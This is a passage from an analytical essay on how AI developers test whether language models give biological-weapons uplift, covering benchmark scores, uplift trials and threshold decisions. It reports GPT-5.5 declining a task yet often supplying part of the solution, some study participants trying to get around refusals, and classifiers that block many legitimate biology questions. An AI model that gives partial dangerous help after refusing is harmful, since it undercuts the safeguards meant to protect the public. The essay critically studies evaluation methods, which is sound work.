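The scoring is all or nothing, which helps explain why the experts' score seems so low. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each correctly 78% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the expert gets the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.78 to the power of 6). A modest advantage on single statements can double the final score. Someone who judged 87% of the statements correctly would score 43%, and someone who judged 90% correctly would score 53%.

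| Who took the test | Score | Share of experts beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, before release (April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |

The last row comes from SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, which was the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outperform every expert who had taken the test.

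These scores are good evidence that the systems can give specialist advice on a laboratory problem described in writing. The test's designers also took care to prevent the systems from looking up the answers, which would have made the test worthless. Most benchmarks are much weaker in this respect.

But the experts who averaged 22% grow viruses and run experiments for a living, even though they usually disagree with the answer key on some part of a hard question. So people can succeed in a laboratory without a high score on this test, and a system can score highly without giving its user the other abilities that laboratory work requires. SecureBio's explanation for the models' scores is that each answer represents a consensus of several experts, which language models predict surprisingly well because they have learned from so many people's writing. In practice, a virologist who is stuck also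 asks several colleagues, so a single expert working alone may be too weak a comparison.

It is also unclear who could use the advice, since someone has to get far enough with an experiment to have a specific problem and then describe it well. SecureBio replies that manuals, tutorials and the same AI systems can bring a beginner to that point, and that the test covers the problems where people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance. This is plausible, but the test doesn't check it, since no beginners take part. The test also doesn't measure how hazardous the advice is, because it covers methods that researchers use every day and SecureBio left out the most dangerous material.

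The dates also suggest that outscoring experts is not enough to meet the threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro outscored the median expert in February 2024, 15 months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also scored above the experts' average, but Anthropic still judged it sufficiently far below CBRN-3.

Anthropic called the test saturated because even its older model had passed the experts' average. Ho and Berg think this is probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8% and flawed questions could hardly explain the whole gap to 100%. They are right that the test could still tell models apart, as GPT-5.5's later score confirmed. But Anthropic had set its cut-off at the experts' average, so the test could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities once every new model passed it.

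By late 2026, freely downloadable models were also beating the median expert on a related test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the company Reflection AI's release of Beam, reports that 13 such models all scored at least 43% on SecureBio's test of practical molecular biology, where 33% is enough to beat the median expert. Reflection AI cautions that these scores don't establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve anyone's experiments. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", partly because Beam didn't materially add to the threat from comparable open models. Under that standard, an expert-level score may not raise a model's risk rating if comparable models already score as high.

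### Eight developers' tests

Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI developers had published about biological risk by June 2025. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common were the Virology Capabilities Test and parts of two others, LAB-Bench and WMDP.

They consider the other two much less informative. One part of LAB-Bench takes published laboratory protocols, inserts an error and asks the system to find it. It isn't clear that these errors resemble the ones people make, and an attacker could read the correct protocol. Many WMDP questions resemble those in a science quiz. In early 2023, systems were mostly below experts on public biology benchmarks, but they had since reached or come close to the top of the scale on most of them, so these tests were no longer reassuring.

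The private tests might be better, but outsiders can't tell. Anthropic didn't publish the grading list for its planning trial, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no cut-off for any individual test. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing to show whether they had tested for biological risk. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of where people fail could help an attacker. Ho and Berg doubt that this explains all the secrecy, since knowing the range of possible scores would hardly help an attacker.

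Anthropic disclosed the most, so it also attracts the most criticism. It reported ten kinds of test for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers with a trial that measured how much a model helped people, although Ho and Berg note that OpenAI and Meta had tried this with older models.

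None of these tests measured the physical steps. Sceptics argue that handling biological material takes skills that people learn through practice and can't put into words, and that a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg think the sceptics may overstate the first point, because the virologists they cite don't single out manual skill as the main obstacle. Anthropic was also unsure, and only laboratory trials could settle the question.

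Ho and Berg conclude that the tests don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They also think Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are compatible because the tests were too weak to establish the danger or rule it out.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

Elicitation causes the most trouble when a developer wants to rule out a capability. For example, when SecureBio tested Opus 4 on questions about especially dangerous human pathogens, the model refused to answer more than 90% of them. On the questions it did answer, it scored higher than GPT-5.5 did on the whole test.

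Suppose a model refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets 7 of the other 10 right. Its score is 7%, far below the experts, although it may be able to answer most of the questions correctly. Counting only the questions it answered gives 70%, but this could be too high if the model refused the harder ones. Neither number measures what someone could get from the model after bypassing its refusals.

Refusals also distorted a comparison in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). On a long virology test, people working with language models outscored the average model working alone. But two of the four models had refused most or all of the questions, which lowered the models' average, so the gap doesn't show that human judgment adds a lot.

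Developers can avoid most refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did this for Opus 4, but on one of the long virology tasks the finished models scored higher than the helpful-only ones. So a helpful-only version may not show the best a model can do. A model may also refuse and still help with the task. In one of SecureBio's tasks, GPT-5.5 declined in every run but often went on to provide part of the solution.

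Trivial formatting details can also affect scores. Reflection AI's testers asked models to write "ANSWER:" followed by a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the scoring program treated their answers as missing until the testers corrected for it.

Testers also have to decide how many attempts to count. Anthropic gave Opus 4 a set of questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. The model averaged 45%, but taking the best of 30 answers to each question raised its score to 81%. Anthropic used the average, reasoning that an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. That is sensible for an amateur who can't check the answers, but the higher figure would be more relevant for someone who can.

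SecureBio runs every model in the same configuration for its public dashboard of biology scores, which is the fair way to compare them. But standard settings aren't enough for a developer who wants to rule out a danger. The developer needs to know the best result that anyone could get from one particular model, and the settings that produce it may not suit any other.

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer on its own, as "High" in biology and chemistry, and activated the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was acting as a precaution. Ho and Berg regard "High" and CBRN-3 as roughly equivalent, although the two companies compared a model's help with that of tools from different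 years.

Two companies came to the same view within two months, but this is only weak evidence that the view was correct, because they relied on some of the same public benchmarks and OpenAI knew what Anthropic had done.

One objection to both decisions is that "we cannot rule it out" can never turn out to be false, because it describes the testers' confidence rather than the model. Whether a later study found Opus 4 useful or useless to amateurs, Anthropic would still have been right that it couldn't be sure in May 2025. If developers never say whether a model has reached a threshold, nobody can learn from the outcome whether the tests were any good.

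The phrase has some content. Anthropic ruled out CBRN-3 for Sonnet 4 using the same tests, and it ruled out the next threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programs, for Opus 4. So a model could get a clean result, but there is no fixed line between ruling out a threshold and failing to rule it out. Opus 4's ratio in the planning trial was within Anthropic's published limit, and Anthropic still found it too close. The standard it actually used was "sufficiently far below", and it gave no figure for that.

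Anthropic argues in its defense that missing a dangerous capability would do far more harm than a false alarm. It describes an AI-assisted biological attack as unlikely but high-impact. Under Karnofsky's rule for weighing misses against false alarms, safeguards can therefore be worthwhile even for a model that probably lacks the ability to assist one.

The strength of this defense depends on how burdensome the safeguards are. The classifiers needed moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests, though Anthropic could exempt vetted researchers. That burden is small relative to the risk. If crossing the threshold had meant withholding Opus 4, a false alarm would have done far more harm, and Anthropic would have needed better evidence than a handful of conflicting tests. The defense would be much weaker for a policy that halts development.

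The safeguards may be justified because omitting them by mistake could do more harm than applying them unnecessarily, but the activation of ASL-3 does not prove that by May 2025 AI systems could help amateurs build weapons. Anthropic said it would continue testing and might return the model to ASL-2. In September it still described the safeguards as a precaution. It had warned that determining whether a model has reached a threshold takes longer as models get closer to it, so the uncertainty can last for months.

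Better reporting would make such decisions easier to check. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and proposed a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for how developers report their chemical and biological tests. It asks developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, which model version they tested, which safeguards were active, how they elicited the model's best performance, and how they recruited the people they compared it with. It also asks them to state what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they committed to this before seeing the results. For Opus 4, that would have meant explaining in advance what to conclude from a ratio just under 2.8.

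McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when a detail is too dangerous to publish, it be shown to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, whose statement would be printed in the report. This would help with the planning trial, which they mention as a valuable test that outsiders can't properly examine. The first version of the standard mainly covers question sets and gives only preliminary guidance for trials with people. It also addresses the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests. Even if Anthropic had published every detail of the planning trial, readers wouldn't know whether the people who wrote better plans would have done better in a laboratory.

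## Trials that measure help to novices

The planning trial for Claude Opus 4 assessed people's written plans, which nobody tested in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, researchers ran the largest public trial so far of beginners doing physical laboratory work. Beginners with AI systems completed the work no more often than those with only the internet, but the trial was too small to rule out that the systems had doubled a beginner's chances.

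### How an uplift study works

An uplift study randomly assigns people to two groups that attempt the same task. The control group can use the internet, and the other group can use the internet and an AI system. Researchers then compare the results. The control group has internet access because an AI system that only repeats what a search engine would find provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

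Random assignment matters because people who choose to use an AI system differ from people who don't. If participants picked their own group, the most motivated might all choose the AI system and do better because they tried harder. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly between the groups, more reliably when the groups are larger. Careful researchers also don't tell graders which group produced each result, and they register their main outcome in advance so that they can't choose the most striking one afterwards.

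Participants can't safely do the dangerous task, so researchers use a substitute. In a desk study, participants answer questions about a dangerous process or plan it on paper, without doing any of the physical work. In a wet-lab trial, they carry out similar steps with harmless materials.

### The desk studies of January 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4. Everyone worked on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody learned a complete process. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

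The experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than the experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. The larger differences among experts may not mean that experts benefit more, because the two groups used different versions of the model. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while some of the students spent time trying to get around the standard version's refusals.

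None of these gains was statistically significant. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time, so researchers who make many comparisons will get some significant results by luck. OpenAI's five measures, five tasks and two groups of people allowed 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 92%. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.1% for 50 comparisons.

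OpenAI applied this correction, but noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without it. Marcus called the correction "needless and inappropriate" and argued that it led the company to underreport a real result. He has a point, because the study's one obvious question was whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and a single question needs no correction. But OpenAI doesn't mention choosing total accuracy as its main outcome in advance, and choosing it after seeing the data would bring back the problem that the correction is meant to solve.

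Marcus also objected that with only 25 people in each of the four conditions, failing to find an effect couldn't show that none existed. OpenAI largely agreed, acknowledging that the study could detect only very large effects and that the usual statistical methods guard against false alarms, although missing a real effect could do far more harm here. A statistically significant result would also have shown little about the danger, since nobody knew how many extra points of accuracy would make a plan dangerous.

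The research organization RAND published its own desk study the same month. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 15 teams of three researchers who played attackers. The teams worked on four scenarios, such as one about a doomsday cult, and each had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours per member. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eleven also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023.

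Four biology experts and four security experts rated each plan from 1 to 9. RAND combined the ratings for biological and operational feasibility with a geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The lower score makes sense because an attack fails if either the biology or the operation fails.

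Mouton and colleagues found no significant difference between plans written with and without a model. According to the website AI CERTs, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. The best plan came from a team that was skilled with language models but had no biological or operational background. This is weak evidence that a model helps, because 11 of the 15 teams had one and one of those teams was likely to come first anyway.

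The study was too small to show much about the models. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the participating researchers probably affected the scores much more than access to a model did. Each scenario also had only one internet-only team, so a single strong or weak team could change the comparison. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) advised using both desk studies to design better research, since neither was conclusive.

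### The wet-lab trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the organization Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had ten or fewer participants or tested only short tasks.

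The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked every AI system they knew of. Before the assignment, all participants took a four-hour course on using language models. They then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

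The laboratory was well equipped, but the researchers gave participants only a goal for each task. Participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They received training only in laboratory safety and could try each task as often as they liked. The five tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless, unrelated materials so that together they wouldn't produce anything dangerous.

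The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI systems did this, compared with five of the 76 without. The table gives the success rates, which for four of the single tasks are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favorable to the AI group as the trial's if AI access made no difference.

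| Task | Internet only | With AI systems | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 0.33 |
| Keeping cells alive | 55% | 69% | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.75 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.76 |

The trial was carefully run. Participants submitted their samples under codes, and the staff who assessed them didn't know who had used an AI system. The researchers counted people who dropped out as failures, because removing them could have made the groups unequal. After the trial ended, but before they knew which results belonged to which group, they lowered the standard for producing the virus. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

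Hong and colleagues write that AI systems did improve performance at keeping cells alive, which slightly overstates the evidence. The difference was significant (p = 0.025) among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but not among all 153. They also tested four single-task outcomes, including this one, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Under the correction OpenAI used, each would have needed a p-value below 0.0125. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, which is better evidence that AI helped.

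The AI group also got further on the tasks that most people never finished. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the steps aren't independent, since anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. Still, the result suggests that the systems helped people start and make progress, though few finished.

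### Why the trial could have missed a doubling

When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large 90% of the time. Biologists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecast lower rates, 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. These forecasts were still about twice the actual rate for the internet group and five times the actual rate for the AI group.

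The low success rates made the trial much less informative. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 successes to reach significance on the researchers' test. If the systems had really doubled the success rate, the AI group would have had about ten on average.

The *power* of a trial is the probability that it will find a significant effect when a real effect of a given size exists. Suppose the true rates were 6.6% without AI systems and 13.2% with them. In a trial with 76 people per group, chance would typically shift the measured difference by about 4.8 percentage points either way. The usual two-sided test requires a measured difference at least 1.96 times that size, but the true difference of 6.6 points is only 1.37 times that size. The trial would therefore detect the doubling only about 28% of the time.

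Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and is easier to pass. This raises the power to about 39% by the same approximation. They report 36% for a slightly smaller effect.

The number of people needed in each group for 80% power is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where p₁ is the success rate without AI systems and p₂ the rate with them. The 1.96 comes from the two-sided test and the 0.84 from the choice of 80% power. With rates of 6.6% and 13.2%, the formula gives about 320 people per group, or 640 in all.

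| Success rate without AI systems | People per group needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|
| 5% | 430 |
| 6.6% | 320 |
| 10% | 200 |
| 20% | 80 |
| 30% | 40 |

An easier task would need far fewer participants, but it would be a worse stand-in for building a weapon. Measuring how far each participant gets is a better way to learn more from the same number of people, because those who fail still provide information.

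### What the null result supports

In this trial, the success rate on the core tasks for beginners with AI was 0.79 times the rate for those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut a beginner's chances of success to about a quarter or multiplied them by about 2.6, so the trial does not rule out that AI systems help beginners in a laboratory.

The result is still evidence against a large effect. Suppose someone thought beforehand that the systems were equally likely to double the success rate or to make no difference. Counts of four and five successes are about 2.6 times as probable if the systems make no difference as they are if the systems double the rate, even using the baseline rate that best fits each hypothesis. That person should then lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 28%, which is far too small a change for a developer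 who wants to rule out a doubling.

Hong and colleagues added an analysis that was not in their original plan, combining all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that the effects on different tasks are related, so tasks with many successes help to estimate the effect on tasks with few. The model also accounts for differences in skill between participants.

For a typical task of this kind, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI systems multiply the success rate by 1.42. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that the systems help at all. The trial's best estimate is therefore a modest benefit, which readers would miss if they saw only the headline of "no significant difference".

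The 2.62 figure also isn't an upper limit on how much the systems could help with a whole project, because the estimate is for one typical task. If a project had three independent steps and the systems multiplied the success rate on each by 1.42, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of about 2.9. The steps in the trial weren't independent, and the core results showed no such compounding, but there were so few successes that the trial could easily have missed it.

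Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, but the results can't settle whether Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3 was a false alarm. They make it less likely that the models help beginners a great deal, but Anthropic's threshold isn't numerical, so nobody can tell whether a factor of 1.4 would meet it.

### Hands-on skill and its critics

Language models helped beginners much more in a desk study from the same period. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The study had only 57 participants, and the ratio for correct answers isn't directly comparable with the ratio for completed experiments, but the difference is large and several of the same models were available in both studies.

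The usual explanation is *tacit knowledge*, meaning skill that people gain through practice and can't fully put into words. An experienced biologist can see when cells in a dish are unhealthy. A language model can describe the signs, but the beginner still has to recognize them. If amateurs fail because they lack this skill, the premise behind Amodei's 2023 forecast is wrong.

OpenAI's desk study provides some support for this argument. OpenAI was surprised at how much dangerous information was already easy to find online, and noted that bioterrorism has still been rare. It concluded that the main obstacle was more likely to be something other than information, such as access to a laboratory or expertise in the field. But bioterrorism might also be rare because very few people want to attempt it, in which case its rarity is weak evidence that it is hard.

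Others think that knowledge matters more. Mouton and colleagues say the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological attack failed because the cult didn't understand the bacterium it was working with. An AI system might supply such knowledge. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The wet-lab trial gives some reason to doubt this for beginners, since only 5% of the AI group completed even the simplified core tasks. The trial is weaker evidence about people with more training or determination.

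The trial's results for single tasks don't fit the tacit-knowledge argument very well. Without a mentor or an AI system, 55% of the internet group managed to keep cells alive. This task should be a good example of tacit skill, because it requires clean technique and a trained eye, which biologists usually learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be much harder, so experts misjudged the difficulty here, as they had with chess.

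Much of the difficulty of assembling DNA, by contrast, lies in working out which pieces and materials to use, which a person could do at a desk. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that AI systems would raise the success rate on this task from 58.5% to 85.5%, the largest gain they assumed for any core task. Instead, the AI group did slightly worse than the control group. Its members requested materials sooner but weren't noticeably quicker to request the right ones, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These mistakes were a large part of the problem, and better models could fix them without any improvement in people's manual skills.

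Participants' habits suggest that both explanations are partly right. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if beginners need to watch someone do the work. Hong and colleagues add that beginners may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although that is an obvious way to get help with something hard to describe. But people who uploaded more pictures or used the models more were not clearly better at keeping cells alive, so more use alone probably wouldn't have helped much.

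These explanations lead to different predictions about future models. If hands-on skill is the main barrier, more accurate models will make little difference until they can teach that skill, perhaps by watching a user through a camera. If the models' errors are the main barrier, uplift could rise quickly as models become more accurate. Repeating the trial with newer models would help to decide between the two explanations.

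### Old results and new models

The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Some of the models it tested were already out of date when it ended, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had come out in its last weeks, and participants could switch to them. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had outscored o3, one of the models in the trial, on SecureBio's virology test. The trial is therefore an uncertain guide to what beginners could do with GPT-5.5, although the higher score doesn't show that it would help them more in a laboratory.

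A positive result would have lasted longer. If a trial shows that the models of 2025 help beginners, the better models of 2026 probably help them too. But a reassuring finding that the models don't help may no longer hold a year later.

A larger trial would probably be even slower. The laboratory in Cambridge handled 153 people in eight weeks, working in two shifts. At that rate, a trial with 640 people would take more than four rounds, or about eight months, not counting analysis. Several laboratories could share the work, but they would need the same equipment and consistent assessment, and the trial would cost much more.

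No wet-lab trial with 2026 models seems to have been published by early October 2026, and no controlled wet-lab trial seems to have tested trained biologists with AI systems from any year. The second gap may be more serious. Biologists already have the manual skills that the participants in Cambridge lacked, and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. A model that is nearly useless to a beginner could still help a biologist with the one step they don't know how to do.

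### What a safe trial leaves out

A safe trial has to leave out much of what an attacker would face. The participants in Cambridge worked openly on separate tasks in a stocked laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to obtain the materials and equipment, combine the steps and avoid attracting attention. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether anyone could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project. A beginner who succeeded in the trial might still fail at the parts it left out, and an AI system might or might not help with them.

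In other ways, the trial was harder than real life. Participants had about 156 hours in the laboratory, couldn't study the tasks at home or ask other people for advice, and had to stop when the eight weeks ended. A determined attacker could work for a year and ask for help under a false pretext. Hong and colleagues also advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate, but for other reasons. Newer models, added tools and more practiced users could all increase the help that beginners get.

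The trial also measured the effect on ordinary volunteers, but the danger may come from someone exceptional. If one person in 1,000 had the talent and patience to succeed with an AI system's help, a group of 77 would have about a 7% chance of including at least one such person. A finding that the average participant gained little would then be almost no evidence about how much the system helps exceptional people.

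Researchers could make a trial more realistic by using a process closer to that of a real weapon, but participants would learn something dangerous. OpenAI limited the size of its desk study because each repetition would expose another group of people to information about biological threats. Researchers can therefore safely include fewer people in a more realistic trial, even though they need more because beginners rarely succeed.

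## The 2026 threshold for help to experts

A trained biologist already has many of the skills that the beginners in Cambridge lacked, so an AI system might be more dangerous in a biologist's hands than in a beginner's. Anthropic has a separate threshold, CB-2, for help to experts. In June 2026 it released a new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, went on general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions concludes that the model falls short of CB-2, but calls this judgment much less clear than it was for earlier models.

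### How the wording changed

CB-1, the lower threshold, closely resembles the CBRN-3 threshold of 2025 and concerns help with known weapons for people with a basic technical background. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic has in mind a well-funded team that would otherwise need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists but could complete the whole project with the model instead.

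This wording comes from version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.2, from April 2026, described CB-2 differently. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic commented that the April wording, read literally, covered the help that "many models already" gave. Anthropic said that this reading didn't match the risks it was worried about, and that it would probably revise the text.

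| Threshold | Who gets help | How much help | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significant | Catastrophic |
| CB-2, April 2026 | For example, moderately resourced teams with experts | Significant | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| CB-2, June 2026 | A well-resourced team | Replaces a scarce specialist | Catastrophic |

The revision made a difference for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which comes close to the April standard, at least for the amount of help. The June standard requires the model to replace the specialist, and Anthropic concluded that it mostly can't. The company raised the bar for danger, much as critics were accused of raising the bar for intelligence after Deep Blue. In Anthropic's defense, it had said in April that a change was likely,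 and a threshold that many models have already met doesn't help decide what to do about the next one. But outsiders can't easily tell a clarification from a concession when the same company builds the model and writes the threshold.

Other companies offer little to compare this threshold with. OpenAI's highest threshold covers help that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, but Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI had not yet published a test for it. Google DeepMind had no equivalent.

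### Tests no longer fixed in advance

The 2026 policy also changed how Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Earlier versions named in advance the tests whose results would indicate a crossing. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.2 instead calls for "a compelling argument" that the model doesn't significantly raise the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. Anthropic makes this argument in the system card, after seeing the test results.

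Anthropic's reason is that tests may not cleanly separate safe models from dangerous ones, so a company may spend a long time in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its experience with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 supports this, since the cut-offs it had chosen gave contradictory results. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports, which it planned to issue every three to six months. They cover the risk from all its models together with their safeguards. Where safeguards keep a risk low, Anthropic says it may analyze the threshold in less detail, because less depends on whether a model has crossed it.

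Giving up cut-offs that nobody had validated is reasonable, but a company can now decide what a result means after seeing it, which the STREAM reporting standard tries to prevent. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI commentator thezvi agreed with how Anthropic had classified that model but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down". In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August report and hadn't done so.

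### What testers found in Mythos 5

The strongest evidence that the threshold had been crossed came from a harmless exercise in planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs, three specialists in plant diseases and three general microbiologists, each teamed up with someone skilled at using language models. Each pair had 16 hours and used Mythos 5. Independent experts ranked two of the generalist pairs above all three specialist pairs for both scientific quality and feasibility. They estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

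Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model made up for the difference in specialist knowledge. With only six pairs, though, luck plays a large part. If generalists and specialists were equally good, generalist pairs would take the top two places one time in five, so this is very weak evidence that the generalists were better. For CB-2, however, equal performance would be worrying enough. A bigger problem is that every pair had the model, so nobody knows how the generalists would have ranked without it. Nobody grew a crop to test the plans, either.

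Two automated tests came from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. In one, Mythos 5 received measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicted the measurements for others, and designed new sequences to score as high as possible. Dyno had given this task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5 averaged above the 75th percentile of this group on design and above the 90th on prediction. In the other test, Mythos 5 had to predict which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble properly. Every Anthropic model tested since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had passed Anthropic's mark for this test, so another pass meant little. Anthropic was more impressed that Mythos 5 stayed accurate when given misleading training data, because earlier models had done worse with such data.

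Both tests used unpublished data, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers. But Anthropic calls the abilities these tests measure necessary but not sufficient for designing something new. A poor score would therefore have been more informative than a good one, as with biology quizzes.

Experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model called it the strongest they had evaluated. Several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. In a separate trial, five teams of three used it to plan a catastrophic attack, but every plan had critical gaps.

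Anthropic decided that the model was below CB-2 mainly because it rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new and because it had poor judgment. For example, it often noticed a flaw in a request but carried on anyway, and reviewers repeatedly forced it to retract optimistic plans. Anthropic also expects AI systems to do worse in real work than in tests, and found that getting good scientific results from the model still takes a lot of expertise.

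These are serious weaknesses, but CB-2 is about a well-resourced team, which may already include people with ideas and good judgment. Such a team might instead lack the specialist knowledge that Mythos 5 supplies. Anthropic concedes part of this, saying the model may now be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

### Safeguards without a crossing

Anthropic restricted the model even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. In 2025, it had added safeguards when it couldn't rule out a crossing. New classifiers on Fable 5 detect requests involving advanced biological research and, in Anthropic's apps, pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted researchers can apply for access to the model's full abilities.

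Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the same knowledge can be used to make medicines or weapons. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Sophisticated attackers can therefore pass off dangerous work as ordinary research. The post also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological programs.

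If dangerous requests look like ordinary ones, the classifiers have to block many ordinary ones too. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sends users to the weaker model. Anthropic says it put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner and will make the classifiers more precise.

Anthropic thinks a determined, well-funded state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model without safeguards, for example by stealing it. Safeguards can also fail for mundane reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's older biological classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to Webull.

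In July Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5, treating it as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. On 1 September it said the same of Claude Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that this judgment depends heavily on tests that people have to run, and calls for new CB-2 tests and an independent assessment. An independent assessment would help more than extra automated tests, because models already do well on those and the results did not determine Anthropic's judgment.

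### One missing step

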